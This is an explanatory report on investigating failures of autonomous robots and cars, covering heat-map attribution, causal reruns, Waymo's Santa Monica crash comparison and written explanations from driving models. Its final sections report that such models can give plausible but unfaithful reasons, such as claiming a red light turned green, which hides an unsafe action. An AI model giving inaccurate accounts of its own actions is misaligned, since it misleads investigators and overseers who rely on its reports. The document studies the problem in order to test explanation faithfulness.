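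In a warehouse, reflective tape and sunlit floors are bright and have sharp edges, so such a map would probably highlight them even if they had no effect on the detector. The experiment did not include occlusion, though, and it used the methods' default settings. Chapagai and colleagues also found that their maps changed almost completely when they gave the final layer random weights. The two results are compatible because a map can depend on the network's weights and still reveal little about which cue the network learned.

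A less direct method did better in a test with a planted patch. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured square to some training images of dogs and then to test images of ships. The method first identified the training images that contributed most to the wrong answer, then mapped which of their pixels had that effect. The more common the square was in training, the more of the map fell on it.

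Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can be used to detect individual wrong outputs. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, using 303,768 decisions from each network. At the original hospital, this measure separated correct from false alarms about as well as guessing, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks. The networks' own confidence scores reached 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the map measure to the confidence score improved the AUROC by at most 0.011 when the researchers had calibrated the combination at the original hospital. In Hanoi, it made one network's error detection worse because the relation between sensible-looking maps and correct answers had reversed.

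The maps were more informative about missed findings. One network's maps were more concentrated on the chest when it had missed a disease than when it had correctly reported none. This pattern is typical of a near miss, where the evidence is in the right place but the score is below the threshold. The confidence score already captured most of this information, although recalibrating with local cases brought gains of 0.024 to 0.052 at the new hospitals.

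Results for driving look more encouraging. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three end-to-end planners that each take images from six cameras. The method searches for image regions that reproduce the planned path when everything else is hidden and change the path when they are hidden. Three statistics on how the attribution was spread within and across the cameras predicted whether the planned path would hit an obstacle, with an AUROC of 0.77. Predictions from the counts and positions of visible objects had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64.

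The results may differ from those for the X-rays partly because object counts are a weaker baseline than a model's own confidence. The planners also only drew paths for recorded scenes, and nobody deliberately introduced a fault, so the study does not show that the highlighted regions caused the bad paths. An investigator might mainly use the method to pick out moments in a long recording that deserve a closer look.

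### The impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are well regarded in large part for their mathematical properties. Both are complete and linear. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that any method with these two properties can fail to do better than guessing at questions investigators care about.

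Suppose an investigator uses an attribution to decide whether slightly more light would raise or lower the detector's score. Let sensitivity be how often the decision rule answers "lower" when that is true, and specificity how often it answers "raise" when that is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for every possible rule

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

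A detector with a single input, brightness, shows why. It scores 0.1 in darkness, the baseline, and 0.6 at the actual brightness of 0.5, so completeness fixes the attribution at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. In one version of the detector, the score rises steadily with brightness and is still rising at 0.5. In another, the score peaks at 0.9 when the brightness is 0.25 and is falling at 0.5. Both versions get the same attribution, but slightly dimming the light lowers the score in the first and raises it in the second. The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, provided they are flexible enough, as neural networks generally are.

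Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs in models produced by ordinary training. They trained networks on eight standard data sets and found that both methods stayed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance. The image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas investigators usually care about whole regions, so the image results are weaker evidence against using these methods in investigations. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or simple occlusion.

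Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. They calculate that, for a 10-pixel watermark and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on the watermark over 90% of the time without false alarms.

### Disagreement and manipulation

Bordt and colleagues found that explanation methods can give different results for the same prediction, and this also holds for images. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their feature rankings was below 0.5. In the X-ray study, LIME and Shapley values agreed fairly well for one network, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.62, while Grad-CAM, a gradient method that works on a late layer of the network, agreed with neither. For the other network, Grad-CAM agreed with Shapley values, and LIME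 agreed with neither. Investigators therefore can't treat agreement between two particular methods as a general sign that both are right.

Tiny changes to an image can alter a map too. Chung and colleagues added slight noise to a handwritten 3, and the network still classified it correctly with high confidence, but LIME's maps varied substantially. They also describe experiments in which attackers completely altered the explanation with changes too small to see. Someone who handled the warehouse frames before the investigators could in principle move the bright spot from the worker to the sunlight. A digital fingerprint taken when the robot saved the frames would expose the edit, but it would not stop a manufacturer from choosing the method and baseline that suit it best, the problem Bordt and colleagues described.

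### Cost, compression and the deployed model

The number of times a method has to run the model varies enormously:

| Method | Runs per image | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forwards and 1 backwards | How the method works |
| Integrated gradients | 20, each forwards and backwards | Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments |
| Shapley values, estimated from gradients | 100 samples | Chapagai and colleagues |
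| LIME | 1,000 | Chapagai and colleagues |
| D-RISE | 5,000 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| Repeated queries with a guarantee | About 20,000 | Bilodeau and colleagues' 10-pixel watermark |

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of regions, so 3 regions take 8 runs and 20 take 1,048,576. In practice, programs estimate the values from a sample of the combinations.

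In tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, D-RISE took 70 seconds per image with a fast detector and 170 seconds with a slower one, on a data-centre graphics processor. If the warehouse robot's own computer needs 50 milliseconds per run, the 5,000 runs for one frame take a little over four minutes. At 30 frames a second, the 1.5 seconds in which the robot should have seen the worker contain 45 frames, so mapping all of them would take about three hours. This is too slow for live explanations but fast enough for an investigation after an accident.

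A bigger problem is that gradient methods may not run on embedded hardware at all, because many onboard processors can only run a network forwards. If the robot stores its model as 8-bit integers, rounding also makes the score change in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Engineers then usually compute gradients on the 32-bit original in a laboratory, which means they explain a different model from the one in the robot. Chapagai and colleagues found that even without compression, small differences in arithmetic between two computing environments changed 0.18% of one network's decisions, or roughly 550. They recomputed everything in one environment, but an investigator can't do that because they have to explain the output that occurred in the warehouse.

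Occlusion needs only inputs and outputs, so engineers can run it on the robot's own computer with the deployed model. This is a strong reason to prefer it in an investigation, despite the extra computation. If engineers need gradients, they should first compare the laboratory model's scores with the logged ones, as with any replay.

### Whether maps help people find the fault

A good heat map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company selling models that recognise dog breeds. They saw images, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. Sound models got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the attribution method. Models that relied on the background got 2 or 3. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for these models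 highlighted the wrong part of the image, but they did not firmly reject the models. They did reject models trained on wrong labels, mainly because they saw that the predictions were wrong.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, only some of whom were warned about possible planted cues. Without any explanation, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. With heat maps it was 3, whether or not the participants had been warned. Participants rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2, only when they had been warned and also had a different tool, which tests whether a model uses a concept the user names in advance.

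Neither study quite matches an investigation, in which everyone already knows that the output was wrong and has weeks to study one event. But other evidence also suggests that explanations can increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. Chung and colleagues cite a fraud detection study in which explanations substantially reduced analysts' accuracy. In *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), surveys of software developers raised the possibility that explanations only support suspicions people already have. For example, a manufacturer's engineer who hopes to find glare may be satisfied with any map that has a bright patch on the floor. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated maps for sufficiency and trust, but such ratings measure how plausible the maps are, not whether they help anyone find a fault.

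Defenders of attribution reply that a map only has to suggest a hypothesis, which investigators can test by changing the scene and running the system again. This approach works best with many maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a model can consistently rely on a shortcut that not every map shows. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique that groups thousands of maps and picks out unusual clusters for people to examine. The technique helped reveal that a model recognised horses by a photographer's watermark.

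Clark and colleagues' results suggest that the heat map would have highlighted the watermark anyway, because it was conspicuous. The finding became convincing with the further discovery that the watermark appeared mainly on one class of pictures. That supports the defenders of heat maps, provided that investigators make the second check. Ruling out a false lead from a map takes one edited frame and a few reruns. Missing a cause that no map would suggest, such as the threshold, is a more serious risk, so investigators still need the list of candidate causes they had before anyone made a heat map.

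## Explaining a failure by re-running it with changes

An engineer who suspects that sunlight on the floor caused the failure can edit it out of the recorded frames, run the robot's software again and see whether the robot stops for the worker. This tests a candidate cause far more directly than a heat map does. But when several causes interact, a single rerun can be misleading. Philosophers and computer scientists who study actual causality have developed definitions of "cause" for such cases.

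Actual causality concerns the causes of one event that has already happened. Type causality, the more familiar kind of causal research, uses statistics to find general tendencies and make predictions, for example that low sun makes detectors miss more people. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* rejects type causality as a way of explaining specific and possibly rare failures. A warehouse may have hundreds of sunny afternoons on record and only one collision. Even if low sun doubled the rate at which the detector missed people, it might have made no difference on the afternoon of the collision.

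### When two causes are each enough

The simplest test of an actual cause is the "but-for" test, under which something caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. English courts use it to establish factual cause in negligence, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in claims for damages.

Suppose the warehouse robot had two faults. Its detection threshold was so high that the robot ignored the worker and never braked, and its brakes were so worn that it could not have stopped within 4 metres anyway. An engineer lowers the threshold in a simulation, and the robot still hits the worker because its brakes are worn. The engineer then restores the threshold and fits new brakes, and the robot still hits the worker because it never brakes. According to the but-for test, neither fault caused the collision.

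This situation is called overdetermination. In the standard example, two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. The but-for test also fails when one cause produces the outcome before another can, which is called preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so under the test her throw doesn't count as a cause.

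Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles both cases by applying the but-for test under altered circumstances. If the second arsonist doesn't light his match, the fire depends on the first match, so the first match is a cause. The second match is a cause by the same reasoning. The robot's brakes also count as a cause because the collision would depend on them if the threshold were right.

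Halpern's later version of the definition is easier to follow for preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes it as letting the analyst hold some facts at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because removing it makes no difference whichever actual facts are held fixed.

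All these verdicts depend on what the analyst includes in the model. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that one thing may cause another in one causal model but not in a different model of the same event. If the engineer's simulator assumes new brakes, it will wrongly show that a lower threshold would have prevented the collision, and rerunning the same simulator will not expose the mistake.

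### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Two 2026 papers by overlapping groups at King's College London and Rice University turned these ideas into a procedure for autonomous machines. Both use a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. Their causal model has a variable for each obstacle (present or removed), and its only outcome is whether the car fails in the same way as in the original run.

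Let V be the set of all obstacles in the original scene, F the original failure, and R(S) the result when only the obstacles in the set S are on the track. The definitions are then:

- A **sufficient explanation** is a set S for which R(S) = F, while no smaller set within S gives F.
- A **necessary explanation** is a set N for which R(V without N) ≠ F, while removing only part of N still gives F.
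- The **degree of responsibility** of an obstacle is 1/|N|, where |N| is the number of obstacles in the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. If no necessary explanation contains it, its responsibility is 0.

The same definitions apply to the robot with two faults, where "removing" a fault means repairing it. The high threshold is a sufficient explanation on its own, and so are the worn brakes. The only necessary explanation contains both, so each fault has a responsibility of 1/2.

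Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* introduced a measure of responsibility with an election example. If a candidate wins 6–5, one changed vote would reverse the result, so each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, six voters would have to change sides, so each supporter's responsibility falls to 1/6.

Responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Blame is the responsibility that someone acting without all the facts should expect to bear, given what they know. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, though none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. Blame fits a robot maker's position before an accident better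 than responsibility does, because courts ask what the maker could have foreseen.

### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

Yaacov and colleagues use one crash to show why an investigator may need both kinds of explanation. The car hit obstacle 6. It crashed in the same way with only obstacles 3, 5 and 6 on the track, but not with any smaller selection of those three, so together they are a sufficient explanation.

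The car still crashes if only obstacle 3 is removed, so this explanation is not a list of causes that would each prevent the crash if removed. Obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also a sufficient explanation, with obstacle 1 taking the place of obstacle 3. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, so they form a necessary explanation, but placing only those two on the track does not reproduce it.

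| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

If the obstacles were parked vans, an engineer would need vans 3, 5 and 6 to study the failure at a test site, and could then vary everything else to produce more failures of the same type. To stop the crashes, a site manager would have to move vans 1 and 3.

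Obstacles 1 and 3 each have a responsibility of 1/2. Obstacle 6 has a responsibility of 1, but only because the car cannot hit an obstacle that is not there. The researchers call this explanation uninteresting, and in later tests they prevented the search from removing the obstacle the car had hit.

Obstacle 5 belongs to both sufficient explanations, but an investigator still has to run the scene without it to find out whether removing it alone prevents the crash. Removing it would be certain to work if there were no other sufficient explanations and if adding an obstacle could never save the car. But an obstacle can also make the car take a safer path. For the same reason, a sufficient explanation guarantees the crash only on a track that is otherwise empty, because a further obstacle might prevent it.

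### What counts as the same failure

A car that crashes early never reaches the obstacles at the far end of the track, so the researchers exclude from consideration any obstacle the car had not observed before the crash. Those obstacles stay on the track during the reruns, however, because removing an early obstacle may let the car travel far enough to meet them.

Under the second rule, *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* counts two crashes as the same outcome if the car hits the same obstacle. In one of the paper's examples, the car still crashes after the researchers remove an obstacle, but in a different place. If the test only checked whether the car crashed, the remaining obstacles would appear to explain a crash that did not happen in the original run. Requiring an identical path would be too strict, because almost any change to the scene alters the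 path slightly.

A set of obstacles counts as a necessary explanation if removing it prevents the original failure, even if the car then drives into something else. So anyone planning a repair has to check separately that the new run ends safely.

The rule also leaves out severity. If an earlier brake command had cut the warehouse robot's impact speed from 1.4 to 0.3 metres per second, the robot would still have hit the same worker. The two collisions would count as the same failure under the rule, even though the slower one might have spared the worker a broken leg. Investigators who use the method have to decide in advance which outcomes to treat as equivalent, and for injuries that probably means setting a limit on impact speed.

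### How many reruns the search takes

With n observed obstacles there are 2ⁿ possible sets, so 6 obstacles require up to 64 simulation runs and 15 require up to 32,768. The first paper compared this exhaustive search with a shortcut based on responsibility:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles, 100 to 300 times, and note which removals changed the failure.
2. Among those, keep only sets that contain no smaller set that also worked, and use them to estimate each obstacle's responsibility.
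3. Starting from a track without the observed obstacles, put them back in order of responsibility until the original crash returns.
4. Optionally, trim the result by testing every smaller set within it.

The researchers generated 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. The medians with 200 random removals were:

| Obstacles | Runs, exhaustive | Runs, shortcut with trimming | Size of explanation, exhaustive | Size, shortcut without trimming | Size, shortcut with trimming |
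|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 3 | 7.5 | 3 |

The exhaustive search needed far fewer than 32,768 runs for 15 obstacles because the cars usually crashed before observing all the obstacles. With 200 random removals, the trimmed shortcut needed fewer runs than the exhaustive search for 12 and 15 obstacles but more for 6 and 9. With 100 removals, it needed fewer runs for 9 and 12 obstacles but slightly more for 15 (a median of 1,261), because poor estimates of responsibility had left it with large sets to trim.

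Without trimming, the shortcut took only about 207 runs, but its explanations were more than twice as long as necessary. Listing seven or eight obstacles when three would reproduce the crash doesn't narrow an investigation much. Encouragingly, about three obstacles were typically enough to reproduce the crash, even in the most cluttered scenes.

Yaacov and colleagues adapted the shortcut to necessary explanations and tested it on 1,500 crashes. They used 15 types of track and two simulators, the simple one from the first paper and a more detailed one called MetaDrive. Each scene had 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had observed. The shortcut needed fewer runs than the exhaustive search in every combination of track and number of obstacles, but the size of the reduction varied widely. On one wide track in the simple simulator, with 18 obstacles, it took 66 runs instead of 300. On the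 curved track in MetaDrive, with 19 obstacles, it took 324 instead of 340, so estimating responsibility took almost as many runs as it saved.

They then tested whether necessary explanations help to find a counterfactual, here a similar scene in which the car avoids the crash. Their method spent a third of its runs finding necessary explanations and the rest moving only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it, at 400 runs per method, with random changes to the whole scene and with DeCaF, an earlier method that uses passed and failed runs to learn which scenes are likely to be safe.

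In the simple simulator, random changes and the new method always found a safe scene, while DeCaF sometimes failed. Avoiding a crash is therefore easy if it does not matter how much of the scene changes. The new method made the smallest changes on average in nearly all settings. On a narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, for example, its scenes differed from the original by an average distance of 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. In MetaDrive, none of the methods always succeeded, but the new one had the highest success rate throughout.

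A small change is more useful to an investigator because it leaves fewer possible causes for the different outcome. If a safe version of the warehouse scene removes the sunlight, has the worker standing and empties the rack, the investigator still does not know which of the three changes mattered.

### From a test track to a street

Both papers assume that the scene is the only source of variation, so the same obstacles always lead to the same result. The behavior of real products also varies with sensor noise and timing, so an investigator may have to repeat each run many times. If each run takes 10 seconds, the 399 runs for a scene with 15 obstacles would take a little over an hour on one computer, but running each of them 100 times would take more than four and a half days.

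The simulator also has to resemble the real world closely enough for its results to apply there. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, describes the work this took in a study of how Waymo's software would have handled fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and data from the cars' recorders, without knowing who the client was or what the work was for. The records were sufficient to reconstruct 91 of the 107 fatal crashes over ten years, but their quality varied from case to case.

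Waymo's simulator reproduces the noise and limited range of the sensors as well as the perception and planning software. For every module, it uses a processing delay that the real software exceeds only 5% of the time, so the simulated car probably reacts more slowly than the real one. Few investigators outside a manufacturer could build anything comparable, and an outsider who borrows the manufacturer's simulator has to trust the manufacturer's checks on it.

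People are harder to simulate than sensors. In a rerun, a recorded pedestrian usually repeats the recorded movements whatever the vehicle does. If the warehouse robot had braked 2 metres earlier, the real worker might have heard it and jumped clear, or stood up into its path. Volvo addressed this problem in its simulations of the Tempe crash by trying 20 variations of the woman's movement. This is a reasonable precaution, but it covers only the reactions someone thought to include.

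The obstacles on the test track also don't affect one another, so the researchers can remove any of them and leave the rest in place. On a real street, removing one object usually changes what others do. According to the NTSB, the girl in Santa Monica got out of the fifth car in a queue and crossed between it and a Chevrolet Suburban stopped in front. An investigator might want to know whether the Suburban mattered because it hid her. But without the Suburban, her car would have moved up, and she would have got out somewhere else.

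Halpern's later definition avoids this problem. The investigator removes the Suburban, holds the girl's actual path fixed and checks whether the robotaxi stops in time. This could not have happened on the street, but it isolates the effect of the blocked view. The track model is too simple for this kind of test because it cannot represent one element affecting another. The researchers plan to extend it to more complex models that account for how events unfold over time.

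A more basic limitation is that removing objects from a scene can reveal only which objects mattered. Rearranging the street in Tempe would not have revealed the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. The method also keeps the shape of the track fixed, so it could not have revealed the mislabelled lane edge in Cruise's map. To find causes of this kind, investigators have to change the software or its stored data, for example by replacing the output of one stage of a modular system with the correct output.

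The definitions allow switches for things other than obstacles. An investigator with enough access could add switches for the detection threshold, the map and the brakes, and search for explanations across all of them. Neither paper tries this, but it would suit the warehouse robot well, since the true explanation could easily combine something in the scene, such as the worker's crouch, with a setting inside the robot.

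### The comparison in Santa Monica

The reruns so far use the same machine in a changed scene. A manufacturer can also rerun the original scene with a different driver, as Waymo did after the Santa Monica collision. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, while the company's model predicted that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

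The statement does not name the model. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, takes the comparison to be along the lines of Waymo's NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Scanlon and colleagues explain how that model works:

1. The imaginary driver takes over the automated car's speed and position from before the conflict.
2. The driver responds after a delay, which a statistical model based on real driving predicts from how quickly the danger becomes apparent.
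3. The driver brakes, with deceleration building up by 30 metres per second squared each second to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared. The model also tries swerving to either side.

This standard is demanding because the driver is never tired or distracted, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that no such person exists. In their simulations of 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes, this driver avoided 10 collisions and Waymo's software avoided 12. But the standard is also lenient, because the driver is given the automated car's approach speed even if that was too fast for the circumstances.

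A rough calculation shows how much the impact speed depends on when braking starts. If both drivers brake as NIEON does and neither swerves, slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes 2.1 metres and slowing to 6 mph takes 4.1 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, so Waymo's result implies that its car began braking about that much earlier than an attentive human would have.

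If the human takes one second to respond, a car at 17 mph travels 7.6 metres before braking begins, so the girl must have appeared about 9.7 metres ahead for the impact to happen at 14 mph. If the same human had approached at 13 mph, the car would have travelled 5.8 metres before braking and another 2.8 while stopping, which would have left it about a metre short of her. The result is similar for response times between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds.

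| Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Waymo's car, approaching at 17 mph | Hits her at under 6 mph |
| Attentive human, approaching at 17 mph (Waymo's model) | Hits her at about 14 mph |
| Attentive human, approaching at 13 mph (rough calculation) | Stops before reaching her |

The robotaxi looks better than a person in the first two rows and worse in the third, although the collision is the same in all three. Waymo's comparison is a fair test of whether its car reacted late, and apparently it did not. The comparison cannot show whether the car should have been going more slowly. Scanlon and colleagues make the same distinction, since they treat the handling of blocked views as part of avoiding a conflict in the first place, which NIEON leaves out.

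Koopman argues that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to visible risks. He writes that a child appearing from between stopped cars at school drop-off is an ordinary event that a driver should expect. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that such a driver might have taken a different route. He is persuasive about what Waymo's figure leaves out, but he does not establish how fast a careful driver would have gone. The 13 mph used in the calculation is also an assumption, although the nearby 15 mph zone makes it plausible.

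Changing the approach speed also changes when the car arrives. At 13 mph, the car would have taken about 1.2 seconds longer to cover the last 30 metres, and the girl, who was moving quickly, might have been out of its lane by then. The calculation leaves this out and has her appear at the same distance from the car. In the Chandler study, the researchers likewise shifted the timing so that the simulated car still met the other road user. Otherwise a car could avoid a collision just by arriving at a different moment, which would be little evidence of how safely it drives.

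Many other changes would also have prevented the collision. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reported that, according to preliminary information from Santa Monica police, the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard. Her choice of where to cross passes the but-for test, and the car's speed may too, but the test does not rank them. For an engineer, the useful changes are those the company can make. Waymo cannot change how children behave, but it can change how its cars approach a line of stopped vehicles.

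In June 2026 Waymo introduced a model that could address the approach, a successor to NIEON called ReD (Reference Driver). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) presents it in full. ReD simulates how a driver's beliefs change as a situation develops, and selects braking, swerving or both. According to Waymo (2026), it can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The announcement gives no result for Santa Monica.

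Outsiders cannot check the 14 mph figure. The Robot Report noted that Waymo had not released video of the collision, and Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the company should release it. She wanted to know what the girl was doing before emerging. NHTSA asked for the video, the paths the car had planned and predicted, and any simulations, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. A roadside camera could record one missing piece of evidence without Waymo's help, namely how fast careful drivers pass a queue outside that school at 8:30 in the morning.

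## Explanations that the system gives in words

Some newer cars and robots output a sentence about what they are doing, such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead". If investigators could rely on these sentences, they could read a car's log to find out why it braked, without re-running the failure, which takes the recorded frames, the right software version and often a simulator. How far they can rely on the sentences depends on how the system produces them.

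### Where the words come from

A trained network has no hand-written rules that could be used to explain its actions, so some researchers trained a second network to translate a program's internal state into "rationales", or justifications in everyday language. They tried this on an automated player of the video game Frogger. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, point out that the rationales imitated labels from non-experts and did not reveal how the player had made its decisions. For a robot, such rationales could not distinguish failures that look alike, such as an object beyond the arm's reach and one hidden from the camera.

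Another approach is to show a video of the drive to a general-purpose model and ask it questions. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reports doing this for six real and simulated scenes with Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. Video-LLaVA had no connection to the software that drove the cars, so it could only infer the reasons for their actions from the video, as a bystander would from watching.

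A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes in camera images, the vehicle's recent motion and sometimes written instructions, and outputs both text and a driving path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this type that first writes a sentence linking a decision to its cause and then plans about six seconds of driving.

When NVIDIA launched the Alpamayo family in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the models let cars "explain their driving decisions". IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) reports that the company meant them as teachers for smaller models, not to run in cars. In November NVIDIA introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge, which has 2 billion parameters and runs on a car's own computer. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives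 a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds between camera image and path. The model writes out its reasoning only when needed, so an investigator may find no written reasoning for the moment under investigation. In December NVIDIA (2026) described a way to use Alpamayo for robot navigation, so warehouse robots could soon keep logs of their reasoning too.

The text may also explain a path that the car never followed. Other planning software can receive both the path and the reasoning from Alpamayo 2 Super, a larger model from June 2026, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. If that software changes the path, the logged reasoning still explains the original one.

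### How a model learns to give reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* explains where the model's reasons come from:

1. Engineers select 20-second recordings of drives and usually mark a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour.
2. An annotator looks at the 2 seconds before that moment and notes anything that could have influenced the decision, such as a red light.
3. The annotator watches the next 6 seconds, picks what the car did from a fixed list and writes a sentence connecting it to the cause.
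4. The model learns to reproduce both the sentence and the recorded path.
5. Further training, by reinforcement learning, rewards the model for reasoning that another large model rates highly, for text that matches the path and for a good path.

AI models such as GPT-5 do most of the annotating, and people handle or check roughly a tenth. Nobody asks the driver why the car slowed down, so the label is an informed guess. A model that imitated the labels perfectly would write what a sensible observer would write, which makes its text plausible but does not ensure that it is faithful.

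NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning raised the agreement between text and path by 37% and the quality of the reasoning, as rated by a model, by 45%. In training Alpamayo 2 Edge, NVIDIA used AlpaJudge, a model calibrated to human judgement, to score and reward the reasoning. Rewarding reasons that people find convincing may well make the reasons more convincing without increasing their influence on the steering.

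The design allows the text to have no influence at all. Let x be the model's inputs, c the reasoning it writes and a the path. The model works in two steps:

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x)

The second step receives the text along with the images and everything else in x, so training can succeed even if p(a | c, x) = p(a | x), meaning that the text has no effect on the path. Suppose that in every training clip with a red light, the label is "stop for the red light" and the car brakes. The network can learn to write the sentence from the image and to brake from the image, with no link between the two.

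Some driving systems are designed so that the text they produce cannot influence the vehicle's path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes systems that produce both from the same visual features. These designs keep the text out of path planning because writing out long reasoning takes too much time in traffic.

### The red light that "turned green"

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort actions and explanations into four combinations. The last three examples are theirs:

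| Action | Explanation | Example | Effect on an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The car stops at a red light, and the explanation is the red light | There is no failure to investigate |
| Right | Wrong | The car turns right; asked why it is turning left, the model answers that it is avoiding oncoming traffic | The error exposes a weak explainer before anyone is hurt |
| Wrong | Right | The car drives through a red light, and the explanation is that it should have stopped | The failure comes to light |
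| Wrong | Wrong | The car drives through a red light, and the explanation is that the light turned green | The failure looks like correct driving |

They call the last combination the most undesirable, because the car does something unsafe and the explanation hides it. Suppose the car also hit a cyclist who was crossing on green. A log entry that the light had turned green would make the car's behaviour look lawful and the cyclist look at fault. An automatic check that the explanation matches the action would find nothing wrong, since driving on is the right response to a green light. Investigators would need the camera frames or the traffic signal's records to discover the error.

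Even then, the false sentence could mislead them again. They would probably conclude that the car had misread the light. In the experiment they would have had no basis for this, because Video-LLaVA wasn't driving. A network that both drives and writes explanations might have followed the car in front through the junction and written the sentence that usually accompanies driving on. Engineers who then improved its recognition of traffic lights would leave the real fault in place.

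The scheme also uses "right explanation" both for one that matches the scene and for one that matches what happened in the network. If the driving network registered the red light as green, "the light turned green" is false about the street, but it accurately reports what the network registered and would be an excellent lead. "It should have stopped" is a true statement about the street that doesn't explain why the car kept going. Investigators therefore have to check an explanation against both the scene and the network.

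When Atakishiyev and colleagues asked the model a leading question about a scene without a traffic light, it reported a red light. An investigator who questions a model of this kind after a crash could easily get an answer that repeats the question's assumption. The researchers chose some questions to mislead the model, so the experiment shows that such errors happen but not how often.

### Testing whether the words matter

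The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to four driving models. The researchers let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text, and had the model plan again from the same images. For example, they changed "nudge left" (a small shift to the left) to "nudge right".

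Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

effect of an edit = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The percentages below are shares of that movement, calculated from their results. The last column covers a separate test, in which they left the text unchanged and checked whether the path ended on the side the model had stated.

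| Model | Text deleted | Sentence from another scene | Decision rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 7% | 1% | −1% | Too few cases |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 4% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 2% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 14% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

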